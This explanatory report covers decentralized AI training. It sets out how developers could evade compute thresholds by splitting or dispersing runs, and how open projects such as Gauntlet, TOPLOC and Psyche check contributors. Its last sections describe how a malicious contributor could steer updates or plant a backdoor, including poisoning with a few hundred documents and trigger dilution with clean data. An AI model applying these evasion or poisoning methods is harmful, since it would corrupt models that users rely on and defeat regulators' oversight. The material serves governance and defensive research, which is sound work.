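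The decentralized runs completed so far are small by these standards. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. The treaty would have required approval for Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Pluralis-8B. The cluster limit would also have affected Covenant-72B, whose organizers expected each participant to provide at least eight B200 chips. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s by the speeds Rahman lists for chips of that generation, so every such participant would have needed a monitored facility.

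A fixed threshold also becomes less protective over time. Scher and colleagues expect that better algorithms and data will make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable, potentially much more, by the time any treaty takes effect. They set the threshold low partly for that reason and partly because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities.

### Open projects and hidden runs

Regulators can easily find an open project. Covenant AI, for example, recruited participants in public and published the results. It is harder to decide whom to regulate when dozens of people each supply a small part of the computing, and to stop the run if it becomes dangerous. Kryś and colleagues describe a future peer-to-peer network in which machines would coordinate directly and keep working when some of them drop out, so a training run would have no off switch. People who build decentralized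 AI recognize the problem but had no clear solution when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

Governments would still have some influence after training, because serving a large model to many users takes specialized chips that are mostly in big data centers. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve. Epoch AI concludes that officials can't use large data centers to enforce rules on models small enough for open projects to train. The largest published example is Covenant-72B, so this limit currently matters for the proposed treaty but not for the EU or California thresholds.

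A single developer could hide a large run through compute structuring, which means dividing the run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a job above the threshold. Bank customers do something similar when they split a large sum into deposits too small to report. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a divided run by monitoring how much data their customers' machines exchange and with whom, but only if the providers share information. They think work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring workloads is progressing too slowly, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt structuring.

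### What would evasion cost?

A developer could also buy the chips, and then no cloud provider would be involved to notice the run. Rahman simulated this case and concluded that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every current or proposed run threshold using only groups of chips below the treaty's cluster limit. In the simulation, the hardware costs about $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues, and wants to amend their treaty.

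The simulator distinguishes the computing that a developer performs from the computing that ends up improving the model:

$$C_{\text{local}} = C_{\text{throughput}} \times \eta, \qquad C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{local}} \times \chi$$

Here C_throughput is the number of operations that go into training. The factor η covers the losses from spreading out the work, mostly because averaging many separately trained copies is inefficient. C_local is thus the amount of computing that would achieve as much in a single data center. The factor χ reflects limited memory. A small site can't hold a very large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on more data than would be ideal. For the $3.8 billion run, the figures are

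$$2.5 \times 10^{26} \times 0.39 \approx 10^{26}, \qquad 10^{26} \times 0.21 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}$$

The developer would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and get a model about as good as a data center could train with a twelfth of that, or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That happens to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. So the run would be far over California's threshold, but the model would be much weaker than the threshold implies. Rahman notes that χ overstates the loss when a model is only moderately small for its data, because developers often choose such models to save money on running them. At 10^24 FLOP, the memory penalty is only about 2%.

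The figures for large runs depend on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, but the simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies. More cautious assumptions about one technique, splitting a model between sites, halve the effective computing of a very large run. Covenant-72B is a partial check on the simulator and did better than several of its assumptions, but it used only about half of 10^24 FLOP, some 200 times less than 10^26. The $1.6 million estimate is therefore for a run close to what people have already done, but nobody has tried a run on the scale of the $3.8 billion estimate.

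The assumed length of the run matters at least as much. Developers don't train one model for many years, because a competitor who starts later with better equipment would overtake them. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing,

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, of software efficiency and of spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. The treaty is supposed to slow all three. With 6% growth for chips, 50% for software and 3% for spending, expressed as continuous rates, the result is

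$$T = \frac{1}{0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030} \approx 2.03 \text{ years} \approx 740 \text{ days}$$

All the cost estimates assume 740 days of training, including those for the EU and California thresholds, which apply without a treaty. A developer who wanted to evade California's law today and still keep up with competitors would have to finish more than five times faster, which would take more than five times the hardware and cost more than $20 billion. The lower, 740-day estimate applies to a developer who wants a model with particular abilities and doesn't mind getting it late.

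Some other assumptions also favor the evader. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. The simulated machines never report late, and the run would have to stay secret for two years.

### Chips remain the bottleneck

Epoch AI forecasts that a shortage of chips, not of bandwidth, will limit training over the internet, but that forecast is about networks that have to attract contributors. A rich developer can buy chips instead, though spreading them out makes the shortage worse. In Rahman's simulations, reaching 10^25 FLOP over ordinary connections costs about three times as much as in one data center. At Rahman's prices, $3.8 billion buys roughly 75,000 H100s with their servers. That is about half a percent of the world's AI computing by Epoch AI's count, so the purchase would be hard to hide.

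Kryś and colleagues expect US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, to remain effective at least for the foreseeable future. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. The leading companies can also adopt any improvement, and they can better afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. A country short of chips would also need three times as many to disperse its training, which supports their view. Kryś and colleagues also suggest extending the controls to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of a chip's memory.

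### Ways to find a dispersed run

Rahman rates six countermeasures on how well they would work against private developers and against states, and on how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
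| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A chip registry would require owners to report whenever they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Because a dispersed run needs more chips than a centralized one, a registry that covers most chips would be hard to get around. Location checks would test whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers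 both ways, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. A chip in Singapore, about 10,000 kilometers away, would need at least 67 milliseconds to answer. It would also be a warning sign if many chips stopped answering at once.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed such checks in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They favor a central system of this kind, run by a certified third party, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. They expect it to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a manageable though not trivial cost. But they also find significant shortcomings that they think policymakers have neglected.

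Another limitation is that a chip can be at its registered location and still be taking part in an undeclared training run. The registry helps detect these runs only if someone adds up each owner's chips across all sites and checks what the chips are doing.

Rahman also discusses chips that stop working unless an authority renews their license, and chips that can exchange data at high speed only with an approved set of others. Rahman expects the second mechanism to block dispersed training directly, but this seems doubtful because DiLoCo and similar methods were designed to work without high-speed links between sites. None of these features exists on current hardware, and most chips already in use can't be retrofitted with them. Developers can also mix old and new chips in one run, so the gap in coverage would last as long as the old chips do.

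**Whistleblowers.** Hundreds of sites need many more installers, buyers and technicians than one data center, any of whom might report the run. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. Fang (2026), in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, reports that on May 20, 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would similarly reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. Rewards need no new hardware, so they could start at once, but they would rarely reach insiders who work for a foreign government. Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a $1.6 million run than a huge one, because a handful of loyal people could operate the smaller run.

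Every cluster threshold so far counts only computing speed, so a group of chips with a lot of memory for their speed can stay under the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman proposes that the treaty also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The largest model that an unregistered site could hold would shrink from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The developer would need roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run at 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more, around $46 million instead of $31 million. That increase won't stop a determined developer. The extra sites probably matter more, since each means more staff and purchases for investigators to notice. Ordinary research workstations and single servers with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) would remain exempt.

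In a **challenge inspection**, inspectors arrive at short notice, before anyone can clear out the site. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities this way 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. One discovered site can provide evidence about the others. But training with newer methods continues when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

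Money-laundering investigators already piece together small transactions that belong to one scheme, and they could do the same for chip purchases. This should work well near California's threshold, where a private company would spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It should work poorly near the treaty's ban, where evasion is also technically easiest, because $1.6 million is an unremarkable equipment budget for a company or university.

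In the simulations, cutting bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, which explains the "high" rating for bandwidth caps against private developers. Rahman still rejects caps because fast internet costs almost nothing compared with the chips, providers have too many customers to audit, and a cap low enough to work would severely disrupt ordinary households' internet use. Monitoring traffic fails because most of it is encrypted, so observers see only its volume and destination, and a site in such a run can need less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides. Rahman thinks the problem favors evaders, though more research might find a usable signal. Kryś and colleagues are more hopeful, but about runs on rented chips, whose providers know their customers and can share information with each other.

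A broader plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
2. network taps that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors, such as power meters, that show how hard the chips are working
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

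The plan is for computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and one of its goals is to rule out large hidden collections of scattered chips. Some layers seem better suited to that goal than others. Someone has to install taps and sensors, which requires knowing where the chips are. Built-in features could work at unknown sites, but only on future chips that report to someone. That leaves mainly the human layers, which are the closest to ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

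### The state of chip-tracking law

In the United States, the main proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The industry resisted, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the required measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had stated in technical discussions that they could track chips, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

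The chip-tracking bill's best chance of becoming law is the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act as chip measures likely to go into the Senate's version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his support as the last approval that three export-control bills needed to join the package. As of December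 4, Congress had not released the final text, so chip tracking was close to becoming law but not yet required.

How much tracking the Chip Security Act would bring depends on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. A version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Location signals are one option, but inspections or company statements could also satisfy the rule. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the bill, Rehman (2026) objects that it describes the inspections only as "periodic." Owners who can predict an inspection can move their chips beforehand.

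The committee's text also covers only chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not require a developer who hid a training run on chips inside the United States to show where those chips are.

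## How do open projects check their contributors today?

The coordinator of an open project can see every update that arrives, while a regulator searching for a hidden run first has to find the machines. But the coordinator can't see how a contributor made an update, so some projects choose their contributors and others test what contributors send.

### Choosing the contributors

Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute computing power to the run, but in practice the company decided which machines could join. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) count 30 providers in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. Some were companies such as Hugging Face, and others were individuals listed only by their online handles. All the machines shared a private network. Each sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any machine that sent none for six seconds.

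These precautions deal with crashes and lost connections. A machine that kept signaling while it sent corrupted updates would have passed these checks, and its updates would have counted as much as anyone else's. Whitelisting may deter people with a reputation to protect, and it lets the organizers exclude a known contributor once they have noticed a problem, but they still need another way to notice it.

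### One round of Gauntlet

Covenant AI wanted to let anyone join, so it had to judge the updates themselves. It used a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system and reported a trial on a 1.2-billion-weight model. A validator scores contributors by how much their updates seem to help. Gauntlet does not try to establish that contributors followed the recipe exactly, and they may tune their settings or train on extra data.

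In the trial, each contributor had its own cloud storage and posted the read key on the blockchain. Contributors had to upload their pseudo-gradients to their storage during a short window at the end of each round, and the cloud provider's timestamps showed whether the files were on time. Anyone could download the files, so they were easy to copy.

The validator then ran fast checks on many contributors. It penalized anyone whose file was missing, late or in the wrong format. Contributors also sent two numbers from each block of weights in their copy of the model, and the validator compared these N numbers with its own:

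$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{contributor}}\right|$$

Every update in the trial moved each weight up or down by the same amount, α, so this score shows roughly how many steps apart the two copies are. A contributor whose copy was more than three steps away failed. Passing the fast checks shows that a contributor is present and has a current copy of the model, but someone who downloaded the model and never trained it could also pass.

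The main test takes more computing. The validator measures the model's loss L on a small random sample of data D, applies one contributor's update Δ, and measures the loss again:

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

A positive score means the update improved the model's predictions. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training because a single contributor's update is noisier than an average of many. Too large a step can make even a good update look harmful.

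Loss scores fluctuate from round to round, even for a contributor whose behavior stays the same, but rankings within a round are more reliable. The validator therefore tests a few randomly chosen contributors each round, ranks them, and uses the ranking to adjust their long-term ratings. It calculates these ratings with OpenSkill, a system for ranking players in multiplayer games.

An exact copy of a good update gets the same loss score as the original. To catch copiers, the validator assigns each contributor its own portion of data, D_p, for the round. An update should help most on the data that produced it, so the validator compares the improvement on assigned data with the improvement on random data, and keeps a running average of which was larger:

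$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\!\left(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\right)$$

The sign is +1 if the assigned data improved more and −1 if it improved less. The constant γ sets how slowly older results lose weight in the average. Each time a contributor fails a fast check, the validator also multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row remove about two-thirds of it.

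Suppose the people training the home-repair model from earlier adopt Gauntlet, with γ set to 0.9. Clara trains as agreed. Ada submits a lightly altered copy of Clara's update, and Dmitri sends random numbers. Clara's update lowers the model's loss on the random sample from 2.500 to 2.488, so her LossScore is 0.012.

| | Clara (honest) | Ada (copier) | Dmitri (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LossScore on random data, first test | 0.012 | 0.012 | −0.003 |
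| LossScore on assigned data, first test | 0.020 | 0.011 | −0.002 |
| Sign, first test | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| μ after ten tests | 0.65 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Long-term rating | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Final score (μ × rating) | 19.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Share of these three's rewards | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

Clara's sign is positive every time, so her μ climbs to 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65. Ada never trained on the data assigned to her, so it works like a random sample for her, and her sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the table it alternates, as does Dmitri's. Ada's rating is as good as Clara's, but multiplying it by a μ near zero gives a result near zero. Clara could also lose an occasional comparison by bad luck, so the validator averages over many rounds.

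The last row follows from the payment rule. Each contributor's share of the reward depends on the square of its distance from the lowest score S_min:

$$\text{share}_p = \frac{(S_p - S_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (S_k - S_{\min})^2}$$

Here the squares are 19.9² = 396, 1.3² = 1.7 and 0. Squaring is supposed to discourage people from registering under many names. If scores rose in proportion to computing power and one graphics card scored 1, the owner of ten cards would earn 10² = 100 points by registering them as one contributor, but only 10 × 1² = 10 by registering them separately.

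Contributors' rewards are separate from their influence on the model. In the trial, the 15 contributors with the highest scores each got a weight of 1/15 in the next update, and the rest got zero. If only Clara, Ada and Dmitri had taken part, all three would have been selected. The selection therefore protects the model only if there are more candidates than places, and Covenant AI adjusted its rewards to keep a small surplus of candidates.

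The final safeguard limits the size of updates. If 16 contributors send updates of ordinary size and one sends an update 50 times larger, the large one makes up 50/66, or about three-quarters, of the total. In the trial, the software scaled all accepted updates to the same overall size before averaging. According to *Covenant-72B*, the larger run scaled them relative to the median size. Each of the 17 contributors then has about 6% of the influence, but can still choose the direction of its update.

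### How well has Gauntlet worked?

The trial ran for 20,000 rounds with no control over who registered. Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with one they trained conventionally on 120 billion tokens. The two scored almost the same on three multiple-choice tests: 51.0% each on HellaSwag, 71.4% against 71.9% on PIQA, and 59.2% against 58.9% on ARC-Easy. In the first half of the run, the open project's loss fell faster per round, which suggests that contributors trained on more data than the starter script required or found better settings.

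The trial shows that an open project can pay strangers and end up with a normal model. It gives much less evidence about how many cheaters Gauntlet catches, because nobody knows how many cheaters took part, and copied updates would barely have changed the test scores.

Lidin and colleagues also simulated three contributors under controlled conditions. One trained on 400,000 tokens per round, another on 800,000, and the third paused early and stayed three steps behind. Their raw loss scores were erratic, but the long-term ratings soon ranked them correctly. The simulation tested effort and synchronization, but it included no contributors who copied an update or tried to sabotage the model, the cases where an open project most needs to know the error rate.

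Covenant-72B is the largest run to use Gauntlet. On average, the validator accepted updates from 16.9 of the 24.4 contributors active in a round. The other 7.5 may include cheaters, but the validator also turned away contributors with slow connections, outdated copies of the model or weak updates, and it never accepted more than 20 in a round, even if the others were good. These averages don't show how many contributors were excluded for each reason, or how many of the 16.9 were copying or doing subtle harm.

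Even the figure of at least 70 participants is uncertain. Covenant AI counted network IDs and treats the total as a minimum because an ID can change hands. But one person can also hold several IDs, so the true number could be below 70.

Most updates entered the trial model without a loss test of their own, because the validators could test only five contributors per round. When 15 updates were accepted, at least ten were let in based on their senders' earlier scores. Relying on earlier scores works if contributors behave consistently, as a free-rider probably does but a saboteur may not. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could send one damaging update before its score falls, and they introduced the size limit partly for this reason.

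They also acknowledge that the score can miss some harmful behavior entirely. A good LossScore means that an update improved predictions on a small sample of ordinary text. A backdoor may not affect those predictions, because the text doesn't contain its trigger.

Comparing assigned with random data is a narrower check, and the closest Gauntlet comes to verifying that a contributor did the work. If μ stays well above zero, the contributor probably used its assigned data. But the validator records only which improvement was larger, not by how much, so μ is weak evidence of how much of that data the contributor used. In Covenant-72B, different contributors' assigned data could also overlap, which makes it harder to tell original work from a copy.

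Gauntlet also does not establish how much computing contributors did. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the trial used between 100 and 200 billion tokens, because contributors were free to process more than the script required. At six FLOP per weight per token, the total was between 7 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The difference does not matter for a model this small, but a project near a compute threshold could not tell from such records whether it was above or below it.

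### Checking generated text in INTELLECT-2

Two honest contributors to a Gauntlet run will send different updates, so the validator has no correct answer to compare them with. Prime Intellect avoided this difficulty in its next project, where contributors sent text instead of pseudo-gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how validators checked that this text, which consisted of attempts at math and coding problems, came from the right model. A cluster the organizers trusted did all the training.

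For this they used TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to test whether a company that runs a language model for customers is using the model it advertises. The model calculates each token from the numbers in its last layer. Once every 32 tokens, the contributor's software records the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions. The validator later runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the numbers. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model has to generate one token at a time but can process an existing text in a single pass.

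The record is small because the software stores a polynomial instead of the numbers. Suppose it had to record two values, 5 at position 2 and 7 at position 3. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the software can store only the coefficients 2 and 1. The validator puts in position 2 and gets back 5. With 128 values, the software needs 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, plus 2 bytes for a number used in decoding. The total is 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes to store the whole layer's output for 32 tokens in a model with 8 billion weights.

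Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the validator can't require an exact match. Computers store such numbers as an exponent, which gives the rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ and set further limits for the mantissas. At most 28 exponents differed when the same model ran on different chips or with different software, compared with at least 125 when the contributor used another model. The check also detected hidden changes to the prompt. The hardest to detect, a short instruction to praise tacos, changed at least 67 exponents.

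TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. A contributor can also save money by running the right model with 8-bit numbers, and they found only a small margin between this and honest work. They think detecting it reliably may require validators to use the same hardware and software as the contributor. Jaghouar and colleagues, however, write that TOPLOC reliably detects models with reduced precision.

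Slight retraining is also hard to detect, according to Ong and colleagues, and this matters for reinforcement learning. The model in INTELLECT-2 changed a little at every step, and contributors were supposed to use a recent version. TOPLOC can rule out a different model, but it may not distinguish the current version from the previous one. The damage should be limited, because this kind of training tolerates text from a slightly outdated model.

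TOPLOC's designers point out another weakness. A contributor could write the text with a small model, then run it through the large one just to produce the record. Jaghouar and colleagues added further checks for this and other shortcuts.

| Check | What the validator requires | Shortcut it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The large model finds the chosen tokens about as likely as if it had written them | Writing with a smaller model |
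| Ending | The text reaches the length limit, or stops where the model gave stopping a probability above 10% | Stopping early to save computing |
| Assigned problems | The problems match a formula based on the contributor's address and the training step | Picking easy problems |
| Value limits | Reported scores lie within a fixed range | Sending absurd scores |
| File format | The training software can read the file | Crashing the training software |

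Contributors' machines ran the programs that marked the answers and reported the results. A wrong answer marked as correct would pass the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list, including the value limits, as long as the mark was in range. Training would then make such answers more likely. Validators could catch false marks by marking a sample of answers again, which takes little computation for math problems with a known answer.

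### Fines and rewards

The INTELLECT-2 validators checked a random sample of the files that contributors submitted, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the project fined the contributor who sent it and expelled them from the run. Since contributors couldn't predict which files the validators would choose, they had a reason to be honest on all of them.

Whether the reason is strong enough depends on the amounts. Suppose that cheating on a file saves a contributor s, that validators check a file with probability p, and that anyone caught loses the payment r and a fine F. Cheating then doesn't pay if

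$$p\,(r + F) > s$$

If cheating saves $1 and validators check one file in 20, the payment and fine together have to exceed $20 to deter cheating. This assumes that a check always detects cheating. If checks detect it only half the time, the total has to exceed $40. Validators can make up for rare checks with larger fines, but these also cost honest contributors more when a check wrongly flags them, and discourage people from joining.

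Fines do little against saboteurs, who can treat them as an expense. Unless joining is costly, saboteurs can also return under a new name. Gauntlet's rewards are similarly weak against saboteurs, and they attract free-riders who would have no reason to join an unpaid project.

### Witnesses and repeated work in Psyche

Nous Research planned to check updates on its Psyche network by having other contributors redo some of the work. The network's coordinating program supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data and who serves as a witness.

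Witnesses confirm that other contributors' results have arrived. To keep their reports short, they use a Bloom filter, which begins as a row of zeros. For each result received, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the witness changes those positions to 1. For example, if a result's positions are 3, 8 and 13 and any of them is still 0, the witness never received that result. If all three are 1, it probably did, although other results may have filled the same positions by chance. Training continues only if enough witnesses report. A witness report is evidence that a contributor shared a result on time, but not that the result came from training, because a witness would record a file of random numbers in the same way.

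To check the content, Nous Research proposes giving two contributors the same data and comparing their results. It explains that even honest contributors' results will differ, because chips round differently and the contributors' copies of the model are never exactly the same, so it would measure how similar the results are in three ways. One is the Jaccard index, the share of all the items in two sets that appear in both. If one contributor reports changes at positions 2, 5, 9 and 11 and the other at 2, 5, 9 and 14, they share three of five positions, for an index of 0.6. The other two measures add up the differences in value and count the positions where the results disagree. A cheater could fool any one of these measures alone, so contributors would have to pass all three.

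The hard part is deciding how much similarity to require. A strict limit would punish honest contributors, while a loose one would let an attacker push the model a little in every step. Nous Research says experiments are still needed to study how far someone could steer a run this way. It had a theoretical design for verification but called a practical version an open problem. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, which helps build Psyche, also describes the similarity measures as still being explored.

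In the meantime, Psyche used the same solution as INTELLECT-1. Nous Research said in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* that it would screen and whitelist the providers of computing power on its test network, and open the network to everyone later. It therefore relied on knowing its contributors when it trained Consilience.

### Who checks the validator?

A contributor to any of these runs also has to trust whoever does the checking. Prime Intellect acknowledged this. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the validators and the training cluster as trusted, and they list the central server that hands out tasks as a possible single point of failure. Contributors could compare the hash of the weights they downloaded with the one the training cluster published. This protected them from corrupted downloads, which could otherwise have led to fines. But they could not use the hash to check that the cluster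 had trained the model only on accepted work.

Gauntlet is supposed to need less trust because it runs on Bittensor, where several validators score the contributors and the network combines their scores to decide who gets paid. Validators must stake some of the network's tokens, which they can lose if they behave dishonestly. But in the 1.2-billion-weight trial, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of accepted contributors and the checkpoints that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and say later versions could decentralize both tasks.

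Until then, one validator decides what goes into the model. It could favor its own updates or shut out a competitor. Contributors who ignored its list would fail the synchronization check, because their copies of the model would drift away from the validator's. But every participant can read all the stored updates, so someone with enough hardware could check for cheating by repeating the loss tests and publish any discrepancies. A high stake gives the validator something to lose if that happens, but a rich attacker can buy a high stake.

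The rewards also depend on another party. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. It accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network and one of Gauntlet's designers, of keeping control over a system that was supposed to have no one in charge, and of suspending token payments to its project, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The next day, Steeves denied suspending the payments and said he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

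The token's price fell 15% after the announcement, then partly recovered. A fall like that makes honest work worth 15% less to contributors paid in tokens, while their electricity and chips cost the same.

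## How much damage can a few malicious contributors do?

Most of the checks in open projects target free-riders, and a saboteur who does the required work may pass them.

Attackers can poison a model through its data or through the updates they send. In the home-repair project, Boris poisoned the data when he trained on his brochures. Poisoning updates gives an attacker more freedom, because they can replace the result of honest training with any numbers, including those that training on bad data would produce. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) presents evidence that malicious updates harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned examples do. But only contributors can send updates, while anyone who can edit a web page may get text into a training set like Covenant-72B's.

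Attackers also have different goals. Sabotage makes the whole model worse, so the loss rises and the coordinator can return to an earlier checkpoint. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so the coordinator can't detect it from the loss. Searching the finished model for backdoors also has limits.

### One share in seventeen

An average round of *Covenant-72B* had about 17 contributors, so one attacker among them would have controlled about 6% of the update. Even that small a share can do harm if the attacker always pushes in the same direction.

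Suppose that one weight has nothing left to learn. The 16 honest contributors' updates for it average zero but typically scatter by about 0.01 in either direction. An attacker sends +0.01 every round. This moves the mean by 0.01/17, or about 0.0006, while the honest scatter moves it by about 0.0024 at random. Nobody could notice the push in a single round. Over 1,000 rounds, however, most of the scatter cancels out and the push does not:

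$$\text{push: } 1{,}000 \times \frac{0.01}{17} \approx 0.59, \qquad \text{scatter: } \sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.0024 \approx 0.07$$

Covenant-72B's published settings imply that it ran for roughly 5,500 rounds. If a malicious update made ordinary predictions worse, honest contributors' gradients in later rounds would point the other way and correct it. Honest training protects much less against a backdoor, because honest contributors' data rarely or never contains the trigger.

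Early attacks on federated learning were cruder. In 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who took part in a single round could immediately give the shared model a backdoor that worked every time. The server in their experiments did not limit the size of updates. Size limits like Gauntlet's prevent that kind of takeover, so an attacker has to work more slowly.

### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

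*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are safer from data poisoning because they train on more data. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training set, which suggested that they were. In the largest experiment of its kind, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

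With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents also mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning).

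A Covenant-72B contributor trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round, 28 times as many as those 250 documents contain. Nobody has shown that the number stays at 250 for a model with 72 billion weights, or when one of 17 contributors trains on all the poison. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and subtler ones may take more examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested four sizes of model and found that sensitivity to poison depended on both the size and how far training had progressed. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in.

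Clean data can also make poison more effective. In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that some backdoors appeared only after they diluted the poison with clean data. They told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model, without the German instruction, had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poison alone had no effect, and using 20 times as much poison produced German in at most 4% of answers.

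Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose that the tendency to answer in German is the sum of an effect of the task (continuing lists) and an effect of the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both, so the data shows only that

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

and training attributes most of the effect to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger and are not associated with German, which implies that w_task = 0. The whole effect must then belong to the trigger.

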